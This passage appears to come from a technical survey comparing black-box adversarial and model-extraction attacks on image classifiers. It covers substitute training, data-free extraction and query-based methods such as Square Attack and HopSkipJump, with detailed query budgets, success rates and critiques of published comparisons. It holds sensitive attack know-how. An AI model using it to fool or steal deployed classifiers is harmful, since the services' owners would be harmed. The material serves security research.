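One explanation is that an attack only needs the copy's gradient to point roughly towards the target's boundary, which it may do even near an image that the copy misclassifies. Another is that this VGG-16 is easy to fool with almost any structured change of that size. If so, images made by running BIM on an untrained network should fool the target nearly as often as those made with the copy. *DaST* doesn't report this test, which would help to tell the two explanations apart.

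Changing only the copy's architecture had a larger effect than anything else in the paper. These are untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10 with scores:

| Method | VGG-13 copy | ResNet-18 copy | ResNet-50 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 93.13% | 31.70% | 59.71% |
| PGD | 56.14% | 10.04% | 29.10% |
| FGSM | 6.87% | 17.97% | 39.63% |

The VGG-13 copy raised BIM's success rate from 59.71% to 93.13% at the same average distance. VGG-13 has a similar architecture to the VGG-16 target, which may have helped. But this similarity can't fully explain the gain, because VGG-13 was the worst of three copies in the imitation attack's tests on a VGG-16, and ResNet-50 was the best.

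The FGSM result is odd because the VGG-13 copy was the best of the three with BIM and PGD but the worst with FGSM. Its FGSM and BIM rates also add up to exactly 100%. This may be a coincidence, or one of the two rows may list the share of images on which the attack failed. The paper has no VGG-13 baseline trained on real images, so 93.13% doesn't show that synthetic images beat real ones.

### Twenty million queries for an MNIST classifier

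*DaST* gives query counts only for a test on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where the target was the example MNIST model from a tutorial. The attack's success rate levelled off after about 20 million queries when the target returned only labels, and after about 2 million when it returned scores. Twenty million queries is more than 300 for every image in MNIST's training set.

| Untargeted attack on the Azure model | Baseline | DaST, scores | DaST, hard labels |
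|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77.96% | 96.83% | 98.21% |
| BIM | 66.25% | 96.42% | 98.35% |
| PGD | 59.23% | 90.63% | 96.97% |

Hard labels did better than scores here, the opposite of the earlier tests. According to the paper, this happened because the Azure model is very simple, with only 91.93% accuracy on MNIST, and the copy trained on scores overfitted. The hard-label copy also had ten times as many queries to learn from. The 98.35% in the paper's abstract therefore comes from an easy target and a very large number of queries.

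### DST and the reruns of DaST

DST still trains the generator and the copy against each other but changes three things. First, it adds a gate to each block of the copy's network, which can switch that block off so that the copy's structure adapts to the target during training. ResNet-34 copies of MNIST targets skipped 56% to 74% of their blocks, and copies of CIFAR-100 targets (which have 100 classes) skipped 38% to 56%. Second, it trains the copy to match both the target's answers and the distances between its answers to different images in a batch. Third, it drops the branches and class numbers, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many classes the target has.

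On an MNIST target, PGD succeeded 48.99% of the time with a plain generator and substitute, 59.32% with the comparison of distances added, and 70.48% with the gates added as well. When the same paper reran DaST, PGD succeeded 63.34% of the time against this target. DST's lead over DaST varies a lot with the white-box method. With BIM, it was 1 point on MNIST and 11 points on CIFAR-10, while with PGD it was 7 points on MNIST and 2 points on CIFAR-10.

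*DST* also claims the fewest training queries in the Azure test, 9 million against 15 million for a related method called DDG+AST, 20 million for DaST and 30 million for MAZE. But the success rates listed with these counts are for score-based attacks, and DaST's paper says its score-based version converged after 2 million queries. By that count, DST needed more than four times as many queries as DaST, though it also had a higher success rate in the rerun, 95.02% against 92.48%.

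A second rerun comes from Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*. All of the following results are for untargeted PGD with scores against a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Who ran DaST | Copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *DaST* | ResNet-50 | 29.10% |
| *DaST* | VGG-13 | 56.14% |
| *DST* | ResNet-34 | 56.25% |
| Sun and colleagues | VGG-13 | 32.45% |

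The two VGG-13 results differ by 24 points. Training length, the perturbation budget and the particular VGG-16 model used could all have contributed. A success rate for DaST taken from a competing method's paper could be off by that much in either direction.

With PGD on MNIST, moving from scores to hard labels cut DaST's success from 54% to 23% in the original paper, and the rerun by Sun and colleagues found a similar drop, from 59% to 27%. DST's success fell from 70% to 36%. Except in the tests on the Azure model, a data-free attack of this type therefore loses about half its success when the target returns only labels.

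### Query budgets for copying without data

Other researchers try to steal a model's function rather than fool the model. Their data-free methods have the same basic parts as DaST and better-documented query budgets, but researchers usually judge these methods by the copy's accuracy.

*MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) and *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME; Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) presented such methods at about the same time. Both train the generator with an estimate of the target's gradient, which requires extra queries. The attacker sends an image, sends it again with a small random change, and works out from the two outputs whether the change increased the disagreement between copy and target.

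For each batch of images used to train the generator, DFME uses five batches to train the copy. With one random change per image to estimate the gradient, it uses seven batches of queries in all, 71% of them to train the copy. Ten random changes give a better estimate but leave only 31% of queries for the copy. DFME needed 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one change per image, compared with 20 million with ten.

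*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) uses no queries to train the generator. It trains two copies of the target on the same answers, and trains the generator to produce images on which the copies disagree. At least one copy must be wrong about the target on such an image, so the image is worth a query. The method also stores old images with the target's answers and reuses them. Rosenthal and colleagues report that DisGUIDE matched earlier methods on CIFAR-10 with 65% fewer queries when the target returned scores and 50% fewer when it returned only hard labels.

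The table shows the results achieved with these budgets. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. The DisGUIDE rows come from the comparison in *Attackers Can Do Better*.

| Method | Target's answer | Dataset | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | scores | SVHN | 2 million | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| DFME | scores | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 88.1% | 95.5% |
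| DFME | scores | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 89.9% | 95.5% |
| MAZE, rerun by Truong and colleagues | scores | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 45.6% | 95.5% |
| DisGUIDE | scores | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| DisGUIDE | hard labels | CIFAR-10 | 8 million | 87.9% | 95.5% |

The figures in the MAZE row are in doubt. Kariyappa and colleagues report copies with 91% to 99% of their targets' accuracy on four datasets including CIFAR-10, but a rerun by Truong and colleagues gave 48%. Truong and colleagues say they worked from the published description because MAZE's developers declined to share their code. They also warn that their own query budgets leave out the queries used to find good settings, and that results can be sensitive to those settings. An attacker would also need queries to find good settings for a new target.

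Query budgets have fallen only slightly since. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* gives DisGUIDE a budget of 1.2 million queries on MNIST, 2 million on SVHN and 10 million on CIFAR-10. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes budgets of up to 2 million queries as "limited". Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that 20 million queries to a commercial service could cost up to $100,000.

A few real images can replace a large share of these queries. One variant of MAZE uses 100 images from the target's training set to steer the generator towards similar inputs. Kariyappa and colleagues report that this variant needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries and produced more accurate copies. However, it relies on leaked training data, which an attacker in this position doesn't have.

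### Photographs from another source

Knockoff Nets, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced in 2019, is the standard attack with proxy images. As *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes it, the attacker sends the target a sample of ImageNet photographs and trains a pre-trained network on the probabilities it returns. The attacker doesn't need to know what the target's classes mean. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the attack takes thousands of queries, while MAZE and DFME take millions.

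The choice of proxy images matters a great deal when the task is hard. Truong and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy, using three other datasets as proxies:

| Proxy images | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% |
| SVHN | at most 66.6% |
| MNIST | at most 37.2% |

CIFAR-100 did so well because both CIFAR sets come from the same larger collection of small photographs, which makes its images nearly in-domain. For an SVHN classifier, even a copy trained on random noise reached over 84% accuracy. Truong and colleagues conclude that similar images are critical for complex tasks and that collecting them may cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch.

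To explain why synthetic images beat real photographs in attacks such as DaST, Sun and colleagues cite an earlier paper's suggestion that a small proxy set isn't varied enough to train a good copy. A generator, by contrast, works like a proxy set of unlimited size. Sun and colleagues add that, to be useful, both synthetic and real images must lie close to the target's boundaries between classes, since an image deep inside a class teaches the copy little about where the class ends. Images within a class must also be spread out, so that they border on many other classes rather than one.

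The paper's own attack trains a generator with a loss for each property. It also uses 4,000 proxy images and a third network, a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from the proxies. Training the generator to fool the discriminator keeps its output close to real photographs. The table gives untargeted PGD success against a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. The proxies were either bird photographs (CUB-200) or pictures of places (Places365).

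| Attack | Scores | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets, 4,000 bird photographs | 21.36% | 15.65% |
| Knockoff Nets, 4,000 pictures of places | 22.04% | 16.86% |
| DaST, no real images | 32.45% | 19.34% |
| Sun and colleagues, 4,000 bird photographs | 75.51% | 73.57% |
| Sun and colleagues, 4,000 pictures of places | 77.54% | 75.00% |

Their attack loses about 2 points when the target returns labels instead of scores, while DaST loses 13. This fits their explanation, because a label without scores is most informative when the image is near a decision boundary.

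It's less clear how much the photographs contributed. A generator trained only to hit the intended class gave 18.60% with scores. Adding the discriminator and its photographs of places raised this to 28.59%. Adding either of the two new losses as well brought it to about 50%, and adding both brought it to 77.54%. Sun and colleagues didn't test the two losses without the photographs, so the losses alone might produce most of the gain. Varying the number of photographs from 1,000 to 5,000 also made little difference, which could mean that 1,000 are enough or that the attack hardly needs them.

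The paper describes the proxies as having almost no overlap in content with the target's classes. CIFAR-10 has a bird class, but the bird photographs did slightly worse than the pictures of places, so the overlap can't explain the result.

Some methods called "data-free" use proxies similarly. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) guides its generator with available images, which may be unrelated to the target's training data, to save queries. In a comparison of image counts, a "data-free" method should therefore be listed as using zero images only if it has no such proxy set.

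### The same number of queries with three kinds of image

Most of these comparisons change the image source and the number of queries together. *Attackers Can Do Better* is the best available study for separating their effects, because it tests three image sources at the same five query budgets: 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 45,000. The target returned only hard labels.

The three sources were:

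- **Original data:** images from CIFAR-10 itself.
- **Problem-domain data:** images from CINIC-10, a larger set with the same ten classes.
- **Artificial data:** images that the experimenters made with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, by typing in class names or kinds of bird and the like.

The three targets, all trained on CIFAR-10, were a small network called SimpleNet (91.76% accuracy), a ResNet-34 trained from scratch (93.61%) and a ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet (97.14%). The experimenters trained 180 copies of each target, one for each combination of three architectures, three image sources, five budgets and four ways of choosing the queries.

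The main measure, fidelity, is the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the copy and the target label the same way. The table shows fidelity for ResNet-18 copies of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with randomly chosen queries.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50% | 71.49% | 66.32% |
| 5,000 | 88.54% | 82.24% | 69.52% |
| 10,000 | 91.01% | 84.69% | 73.40% |
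| 20,000 | 92.40% | 87.52% | 76.19% |
| 45,000 | 93.40% | 89.64% | 77.28% |

Training a substitute on 1,000 in-domain images worked as well as training it on 5,000 images from CINIC-10, and better than training it on 45,000 artificial ones. The true advantage of in-domain images over proxies may be even larger, because CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 images with downsampled ImageNet images. Unless the experimenters removed the CIFAR-10 images, some of the "problem-domain" images were in-domain.

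The study didn't test photographs from unrelated domains and only compares its results with published ones, which used other targets and settings. In one published test listed in its tables, a copy trained on 100,000 unrelated images reached 88.20% accuracy when the target returned probabilities but only 53.60% when it returned labels.

With artificial images, choosing the queries well helped most at medium budgets. The best technique was usually active learning, which picks images near the copy's current decision boundaries and unlike those already sent. At 10,000 queries, it raised fidelity from 73.40% to 78.55%. The paper presents this as the first data-free attack to work with fewer queries (10,000) than the target had training images (50,000). An earlier data-free attack in the paper's tables came close to that threshold with 60,000 queries, but its copy had only 61.90% accuracy. Some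 attacks that used millions of queries still produced better copies, such as DisGUIDE's, with 87.93% accuracy.

The attack gets its images from Stable Diffusion, which other people trained on an enormous number of real pictures, and the attacker has to know the class names. The ResNet copies also started from ImageNet weights. DaST uses neither a pre-trained image generator nor pre-trained weights. SimpleNet copies, which had no pre-training, reached only 43.49% fidelity with 10,000 randomly chosen artificial images, 30 points below the ResNet-18. The two architectures differ in other ways, but pre-training probably accounts for much of that gap. The reduction from millions of queries to 10,000 therefore depends on two pre-trained models, whose training data isn't included in the count of images or queries.

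### Simple and complex images

The study also concludes that images more complex than the target's training data make better copies than simpler ones. The evidence is a comparison between the copy's accuracy on held-out images from the attacker's own set and its accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images. These figures are for ResNet-18 copies of the same target after 45,000 queries:

| Attacker's images | Accuracy on the attacker's held-out images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
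|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 71.02% | 89.43% |
| Artificial | 95.08% | 77.10% |

The study measures a set's complexity by how hard its images are for the copy to classify. CINIC-10 was harder than CIFAR-10, and the artificial images were easier. An attacker can't see the copy's real performance, shown in the last column, and so will underestimate it if their own images are complex and overestimate it if they are simple. For example, an attacker who saw a score of 95% on pictures made with Stable Diffusion might stop long before the copy was any good.

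The conclusion is weaker as a general rule about complexity, because the two sets it rests on also differ in content: one contains real photographs and the other generated images. CIFAR-10 itself, which is simpler than CINIC-10 by the study's own test, gave the best copies at every budget. Similarity to the target's data seems to matter more than complexity, which may decide between sets that are about equally similar.

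### Copy accuracy and attack success

These fidelity figures are not attack success rates. As with the imitation attack, a copy can return the same labels as the target but have different gradients.

DaST offers three pairs of copies with the same target and design, where only the type of answer and the training that came with it differed:

| Target | Answers | Copy's accuracy | Untargeted BIM success |
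|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | hard labels | 83.95% | 64.61% |
| MNIST | scores | 97.82% | 96.36% |
| Azure MNIST model | scores | 79.35% | 96.42% |
| Azure MNIST model | hard labels | 90.75% | 98.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | hard labels | 20.35% | 28.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | scores | 25.15% | 59.71% |

In each pair, the more accurate copy attacked better. But accuracy predicts attack success poorly across targets, since a copy with 79% accuracy did far better against the Azure model than one with 84% did against the other MNIST target. It also predicts poorly for a single target when the copies learned in different ways. The CIFAR-10 baseline, for example, attacked no better than a copy with 25% accuracy.

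*D-ADD* (2025) gives a reason for the mismatch. Attackers who want adversarial examples try to approximate the target's decision boundaries, and their copies are much less accurate than copies made to perform the target's task.

Overall fidelity can also hide how poorly a substitute copies the target's mistakes, which matter most to an attack because adversarial examples are images that the target gets wrong. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-34 copy in *Attackers Can Do Better* matched its target on 98.44% of the images that the target classified correctly but on only 21.13% of those it got wrong. However, a copy's agreement with the target on natural mistakes may not predict its agreement on mistakes caused by an attack.

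The study tried a transfer attack with DeepFool, which looks for a very small change that fools the copy. Only 0% to 16% of the altered images fooled the target. The paper explains that DeepFool's changes are too small to transfer, which fits the Carlini-Wagner attack's poor results in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mahmood and colleagues. A stronger method would probably do better, but a fidelity of 78.55% does not show by how much.

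For the same target and copy design, the CINIC-10 copies would probably attack better than those trained on artificial images. To estimate how much data an attack needs, an experimenter could run BIM or a newer white-box method on the 180 copies of each target, using the same perturbation budget for all of them. The copies already exist, so the experimenter would only need to query the target with the finished adversarial images.

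## What data query-based attacks use

A query-based attack has no model to train, so it needs no training set. The attacker pays for every picture in queries instead.

The attacker still needs the picture to alter, and if the target returns scores, that picture is often enough. If the target returns only hard labels, a targeted attack also needs a picture that the target already assigns to the chosen class, because the original picture's label doesn't show which changes would bring it closer to that class. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) started each targeted hard-label attack from a random picture of the chosen class. An attacker can reuse one such picture for every image meant for that class. An untargeted hard-label attack can start from any input that the target puts in another class, even random noise.

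A model that returns only its top score creates the same problem, because the attacker's chosen class rarely has the top score at first. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to this setting by starting from a picture of the chosen class. A hard-label attack, which ignores the score, still outperformed the adapted attack for most query counts.

Attackers also benefit from the images that researchers used to tune an attack. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) tried ten starting sizes for the squares against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If each trial used 1,000 pictures, as their other design tests did, the search took between 0.7 and 1.4 million queries. They ran the public model themselves, and other attackers can use the result without repeating the search. An attacker could also have guessed a size, since all ten worked on every picture and the worst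 needed less than twice as many queries as the best.

### Square Attack: random search with scores

The Square Attack alters random squares of the image and keeps each change only if it helps the attack. It shifts nearly every pixel by the full L∞ budget because successful changes usually do so. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide. They shrink on a fixed schedule, to 35 pixels after ten steps and 3 pixels after 8,000.

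A rejected square costs one query, the same as a useful one, so efficiency depends on how often a random proposal helps. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-50 and a budget of 0.05. Each version below fooled the target on every picture:

| Pixels changed at each step | Direction of change within a colour channel | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random for each pixel | 401 |
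| Scattered | Same for all | 339 |
| Square | Random for each pixel | 153 |
| Square | Same for all | 73 |

"Square Attack" explains that convolutional networks process an image through filters that each cover a small square of pixels, so for a given number of changed pixels, a square patch completely covers the most filter positions. The attack saves queries by using this general knowledge of convolutional networks, which requires no images.

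Half the pictures needed no more than 11 queries, but a few difficult ones raised the average to 73. Against a VGG-16, the median was one query, so the initial stripes alone were usually enough.

### HopSkipJump: estimating a gradient from labels

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a way to estimate a gradient from hard labels. It works only at the boundary between two classes, where a tiny change can switch the label. Suppose the attacker wants the target to classify a picture of a dog as a cat, and has a cat picture to start from:

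1. **Find the boundary.** The attacker blends the two pictures and runs a binary search for the blend at which the label switches. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the distance between the pictures.
2. **Estimate a direction.** The attacker adds many small random changes to the boundary image, one at a time, and queries each result.
3. **Take a step.** The attacker moves the image in the estimated direction, further into the cat class, and shortens the step if the label isn't "cat".
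4. **Return to the boundary.** Another binary search moves the image back towards the dog picture, and the cycle repeats.

For B random changes u₁ to u_B, each of size δ, the estimated direction at boundary image x is

(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where φ is +1 if the target answers "cat" and −1 if it doesn't. Changes that keep the label count in favour of their direction, and the others count against it. With B = 100, the estimate takes 100 queries, while the two searches might take 10 or 20, so most of the queries go into finding the direction.

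Each cycle usually brings the image closer to the dog picture. The attack has an adversarial image from the start, and its queries go into making the change smaller. Researchers therefore often report the distance reached after a fixed number of queries. Tashiro and colleagues measured this on 300 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50 target:

| Goal | Median L2 distance after 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
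|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 14.86 | 3.50 | 1.79 |
| Targeted | 65.88 | 33.98 | 18.25 |

Half the pictures lie within the median distance, so an attack has a 50% success rate when its median distance equals the budget. For an L2 budget of 5, interpolation on logarithmic scales gives about 3,400 queries for 50% untargeted success. Targeted attacks were still far from 50% after 10,000 queries. The Square Attack, which uses the classifier's scores, had 99.3% untargeted success against a ResNet-50 under the same budget, with an average of 616 queries.

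### Queries per ImageNet picture since 2017

*ZOO* (Pin-Yu Chen, 2017) showed how to estimate the target's gradient directly from its scores. The basic method changes one pixel value at a time and measures how the scores change. One full gradient for a 224 by 224 colour picture would take more than 150,000 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. To use fewer queries, ZOO searches a smaller version of the picture and concentrates on its most important parts.

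Its successor, AutoZOOM, still needed more than 15,000 queries per ImageNet picture, according to *SemiAdv* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *SemiAdv* doesn't give the attack's goal or budget, so the figure shows only the rough scale.

Later results are easier to compare. All the attacks in this table use scores and an L∞ budget of 0.05:

| Attack | Year | Goal | Target | Success | Average queries | Uses pre-trained models |
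|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 2018 | untargeted | ResNet-50 | 98.6% | 727 | no |
| SignHunter | 2019 | untargeted | ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 129 | no |
| Square Attack | 2019 | untargeted | ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 | no |
| TREMBA | 2019 | untargeted | ResNet-34 | 100% | 27 | yes |
| Square Attack | 2019 | targeted | ResNet-50 | 100% | 2,317 | no |
| TREMBA | 2019 | targeted | ResNet-34 | 99.4% | 443 | yes |
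| ODS-RGF | 2020 | targeted | ResNet-50 | 97.7% | 1,242 | yes |
| Hybrid-Square | 2023 | targeted | ResNet-50 | 100% | 117 | yes |

For each goal, the only attacks listed with fewer queries than the Square Attack use pre-trained models. Newer attacks didn't always need fewer queries. Mahmood and Rathbun list PPBA, from 2020, at 481 queries in the untargeted test on ResNet-50. In 2023, Suya and colleagues still considered random search like the Square Attack's the state of the art for attacks with a fixed budget. The 2026 method from Liu, Shi and colleagues also reduces queries by adding data, using auxiliary images and a reference model.

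Untargeted attacks under an L∞ budget of 0.05 now have little room for improvement, since many pictures need only one or a few queries. That budget allows an L2 distance of up to 19.4 on a 224 by 224 picture. A smaller budget makes the task much harder. With an L2 budget of 5, the Square Attack's targeted average against ResNet-50 rises from 2,317 to 11,647 queries, and its success rate falls to 96.7%.

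These averages usually leave out failed attacks. Leaving them out can reverse a ranking. Under an L2 budget of 5, SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries against Inception v3 and the Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of pictures and the Square Attack on 7.1%. When Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only the pictures on which these two attacks and a third, Bandits, all succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and the Square Attack 352.

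### Using a substitute as a guide

A substitute can save queries even if its own adversarial examples don't transfer, because it can suggest which changes to try. In the method of Tashiro and colleagues, called output diversified sampling (ODS), the attacker gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1. The attacker then computes the change to the picture that most affects the weighted sum of the substitute's outputs:

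v = ∇(w · g(x)) / ‖∇(w · g(x))‖₂

Here g(x) is the substitute's list of outputs for image x, and w is the list of weights. The attacker tries the change v on the target, then draws new weights for the next try. These changes move the target's outputs in many different directions, whereas random noise mostly leaves them as they were. In one test, the target's outputs differed about ten times as much between ODS samples as between samples of ordinary noise.

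This saving disappeared when the substitute was an untrained network with random weights, so it depends on what the substitute learned from its training images.

Tashiro and colleagues added ODS to RGF, an attack that estimates gradients from random changes. They compared the result with P-RGF, an earlier attack that also takes guidance from a substitute. Both had one ResNet-34, and all three attacks had up to 10,000 queries per picture. These are targeted results against ResNet-50:

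| Attack | Success, L2 budget of 12.3 | Average queries | Success, L∞ budget of 0.05 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGF, no substitute | 99.3% | 3,141 | 25.0% | 2,971 |
| P-RGF | 97.0% | 2,296 | 65.3% | 2,123 |
| ODS-RGF | 99.3% | 1,043 | 92.0% | 985 |

The substitute cut the number of queries by two thirds at the same success rate with the L2 budget. With the L∞ budget, it mainly raised the success rate, from 25% to 92%.

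ODS also works with hard labels. Tashiro and colleagues combined it with the Boundary Attack, which takes random steps from a wrongly classified image towards the original and keeps those that stay in the wrong class. They tried it with four networks pre-trained on ImageNet, and then with five networks they trained on 100 ImageNet classes that don't appear in the attack tests. The estimates below are for 50% success with an L2 budget of 5, interpolated from their median distances as before:

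| Attack | Images behind the substitutes | Queries, untargeted | Queries, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0 | 9,000 | over 10,000 |
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 3,400 | over 10,000 |
| Boundary Attack with ODS, 100 other classes | up to about 130,000 | 2,000 | over 10,000 |
| Boundary Attack with ODS, pre-trained networks | about 1.28 million | 1,400 | 7,200 |

In the untargeted test, about a tenth of the images, all from the wrong classes, gave most of the saving. This is encouraging for an attacker who can't match the target's data, but the images were still ImageNet photographs, probably similar in style and quality to the target's. The two sets of substitutes also differed in number and design, so the gap between the last two rows isn't due to the images alone.

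### Generators and unlabelled images

An attacker can also train a generator beforehand to propose changes. TREMBA trains one against substitutes, uses it to produce a first adversarial image, and then improves that image with queries. The attack adjusts the short list of numbers that the generator works from, which has far fewer values than the whole image. Mahmood and Rathbun collected results for both TREMBA and P-RGF on the same ResNet-34 target. In targeted attacks, TREMBA averaged 443 queries with 99.4% success, while P-RGF averaged 5,498 with 98.1%. In untargeted attacks, TREMBA averaged 27 queries and P-RGF 328, both with 100% success. TREMBA's query counts don't include the images used to train the substitutes and the generator.

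Some generators need less data. Suya and colleagues describe one trained on a limited number of images that only partly overlap with the target's data. It learns which changes the Square Attack should try. The *Spanning Attack* needs no generator and narrows the search with 100 to 1,000 unlabelled images.

SemiAdv, by Fan and colleagues, relies much more heavily on unlabelled images. It is a substitute attack, but they present it as a way to reduce the number of queries and compare it with query-based attacks. They split each standard training set in half, with one half for the target and the other, without labels, for the attacker. The attacker therefore has 30,000 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, or 25,000 from CIFAR-10. It sends up to 1,600 of them to the target, once each, and gets hard labels back.

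The substitute then predicts labels for the remaining pictures. It classifies several cropped or resized versions of each picture, and the attacker averages the resulting probabilities and sharpens the average to favour the most likely class. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. The attacker trains the substitute on these predicted labels together with the target's labels, and the predictions improve during training. Finally, the attacker runs a version of PGD on the substitute.

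| Queries in total | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 79.4% | 82.3% | 84.6% | 85.9% | 91.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, untargeted | 74.2% | 76.1% | 78.5% | 82.1% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 47.5% | 62.1% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 84.3% |

Targeted success with 1,600 queries was 62.5% on MNIST, 58.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 54.7% on CIFAR-10.

These rates are high for so few queries. When Mahmood and colleagues gave an attacker the same number of CIFAR-10 images and roughly 200,000 queries, the untargeted success rate was 57.4%. The two studies used different targets, substitutes and white-box methods, so the unlabelled images may explain only part of the gap. Fan and colleagues kept the number of unlabelled images fixed, so their results don't show whether SemiAdv would work as well with 2,500 as with 25,000.

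The claim that SemiAdv saves up to 12 times as many queries is harder to assess. Its 1,600 queries train a substitute that the attacker can use on any number of pictures. The paper compares this total with 10,622 queries for SignHunter on MNIST, but its definition of "query number" doesn't make clear whether SignHunter's figure covers one picture or the whole test. The table also lists more than 10 million queries for a pre-trained substitute, even though that attack sends none.

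The comparison with DaST is also unfair. The success rates given for DaST are identical to the PGD results in DaST's own paper. BIM did much better in that paper and, on MNIST with scores, beat SemiAdv's 91.3%. SemiAdv's real advantage is that it needs thousands of times fewer queries than DaST, because it starts with 25,000 or 30,000 in-domain images.

### Giving every attack the same four models

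Tashiro and colleagues compared ODS-RGF, which used four pre-trained substitutes, with the Square Attack, which used none. In targeted attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.05, ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries. Suya and colleagues objected that the two attackers had different resources, and tested the Square Attack when it also had four pre-trained models.

In their attack, Hybrid-Square, the attacker uses the substitutes to make an adversarial version of each picture and submits it to the target. If that version doesn't fool the target, the attacker runs the Square Attack on the picture.

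| Attack | How it uses the four models | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Ignores them | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | To choose which changes to try | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | To make a first adversarial image | 100% | 117 |

Suya and colleagues describe all three attacks as having access to the models, but the Square Attack has no step that could use them. Its 2,317 queries match the figure Tashiro and colleagues reported for it without any substitutes.

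The average of 117 queries suggests that the first image was enough for about 95% of the pictures, and that the other 5%, or 15 out of 300, needed the Square Attack. This estimate assumes that each transfer attempt takes one query and that the Square Attack then takes its usual 2,317 if the transfer fails. The transfer attack used substitutes trained on roughly 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images, the same dataset the target had learned from.

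The ranking reversed because ODS-RGF's advantage in the original comparison came from its extra models. When an attack based on the older method also used extra models, it needed less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries and succeeded on every picture.

Even the original lead of ODS-RGF over the Square Attack is doubtful. ODS-RGF failed on about 7 of the 300 pictures, with a limit of 60,000 queries each. If those failures used all 60,000 queries, they alone would add 1,400 queries to the average. The reported average is only 1,242, so it must leave them out. Including them gives about 2,600 queries per picture attempted, compared with 2,317 for the Square Attack.

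The test doesn't show that the Square Attack is a better base for a hybrid than RGF. Tashiro and colleagues had already combined ODS-RGF with a transfer attack and found it comparable to TREMBA. Suya and colleagues left that combination out of their table and tested only targeted attacks with an L∞ budget. In the untargeted L∞ test, the Square Attack needed 60 queries even without substitutes, compared with 78 for ODS-RGF. In targeted attacks with an L2 budget of 5, ODS-RGF needed 1,285 queries and the Square Attack 11,647, and it is unclear whether a hybrid would close that gap.

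Hybrid-Square would also save fewer queries against a target with no close public counterpart. On the same assumptions, if only half the pictures transferred, the average would rise from 117 to about 1,160 queries. If none did, each picture would need one more query than with the Square Attack alone.

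## How to compare the families on one scale

A query-based attack uses resources separately for each image, while an attack that trains a substitute uses nearly all of its resources before altering the first image. Papers often report both totals in the same column, which makes it hard to tell which attack needs fewer resources. A fair comparison lists every resource each method uses, then calculates how many images the attacker must alter before training a substitute takes fewer resources overall than querying for each image.

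### The published results side by side

The tables below cover untargeted attacks from earlier sections and two additions. The first is gradient estimation, a query-based attack from *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018). The second, from *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trains a substitute on images that Stable Diffusion generates from class names.

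Zhou and colleagues compared their imitation attack with three query-based attacks. SimBA uses scores and keeps a small change if it makes the correct class less likely. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump use hard labels.

Distortion is the average L2 distance between the original and adversarial images, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. "Not listed" means the source gives no figure alongside the result. All substitute attacks use BIM except the Papernot attack on MetaMind, which uses FGSM.

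**MNIST**

| Method | Real images | Human labels | Queries | Pre-trained models | Feedback | Distortion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute, Zhou and colleagues | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | none | 3.45 | 45.47% |
| Substitute, Bhagoji and colleagues | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | none | 4.75 | 89.8% |
| Papernot attack on MetaMind | 150 | 0 | 9,600 | 0 | hard label | not listed | 84.24% |
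| Imitation | 9,500 | 0 | 17.1 million | 0 | hard label | 4.94 | 99.52% |
| Imitation, small set | 200 | 0 | not listed | 0 | hard label | 4.94 | 71.03% |
| DaST | 0 | 0 | not listed | 0 | scores | 4.81 | 96.36% |
| DaST | 0 | 0 | not listed | 0 | hard label | 4.82 | 64.61% |
| DaST on the Azure model | 0 | 0 | 20 million | 0 | hard label | 4.72 | 98.35% |
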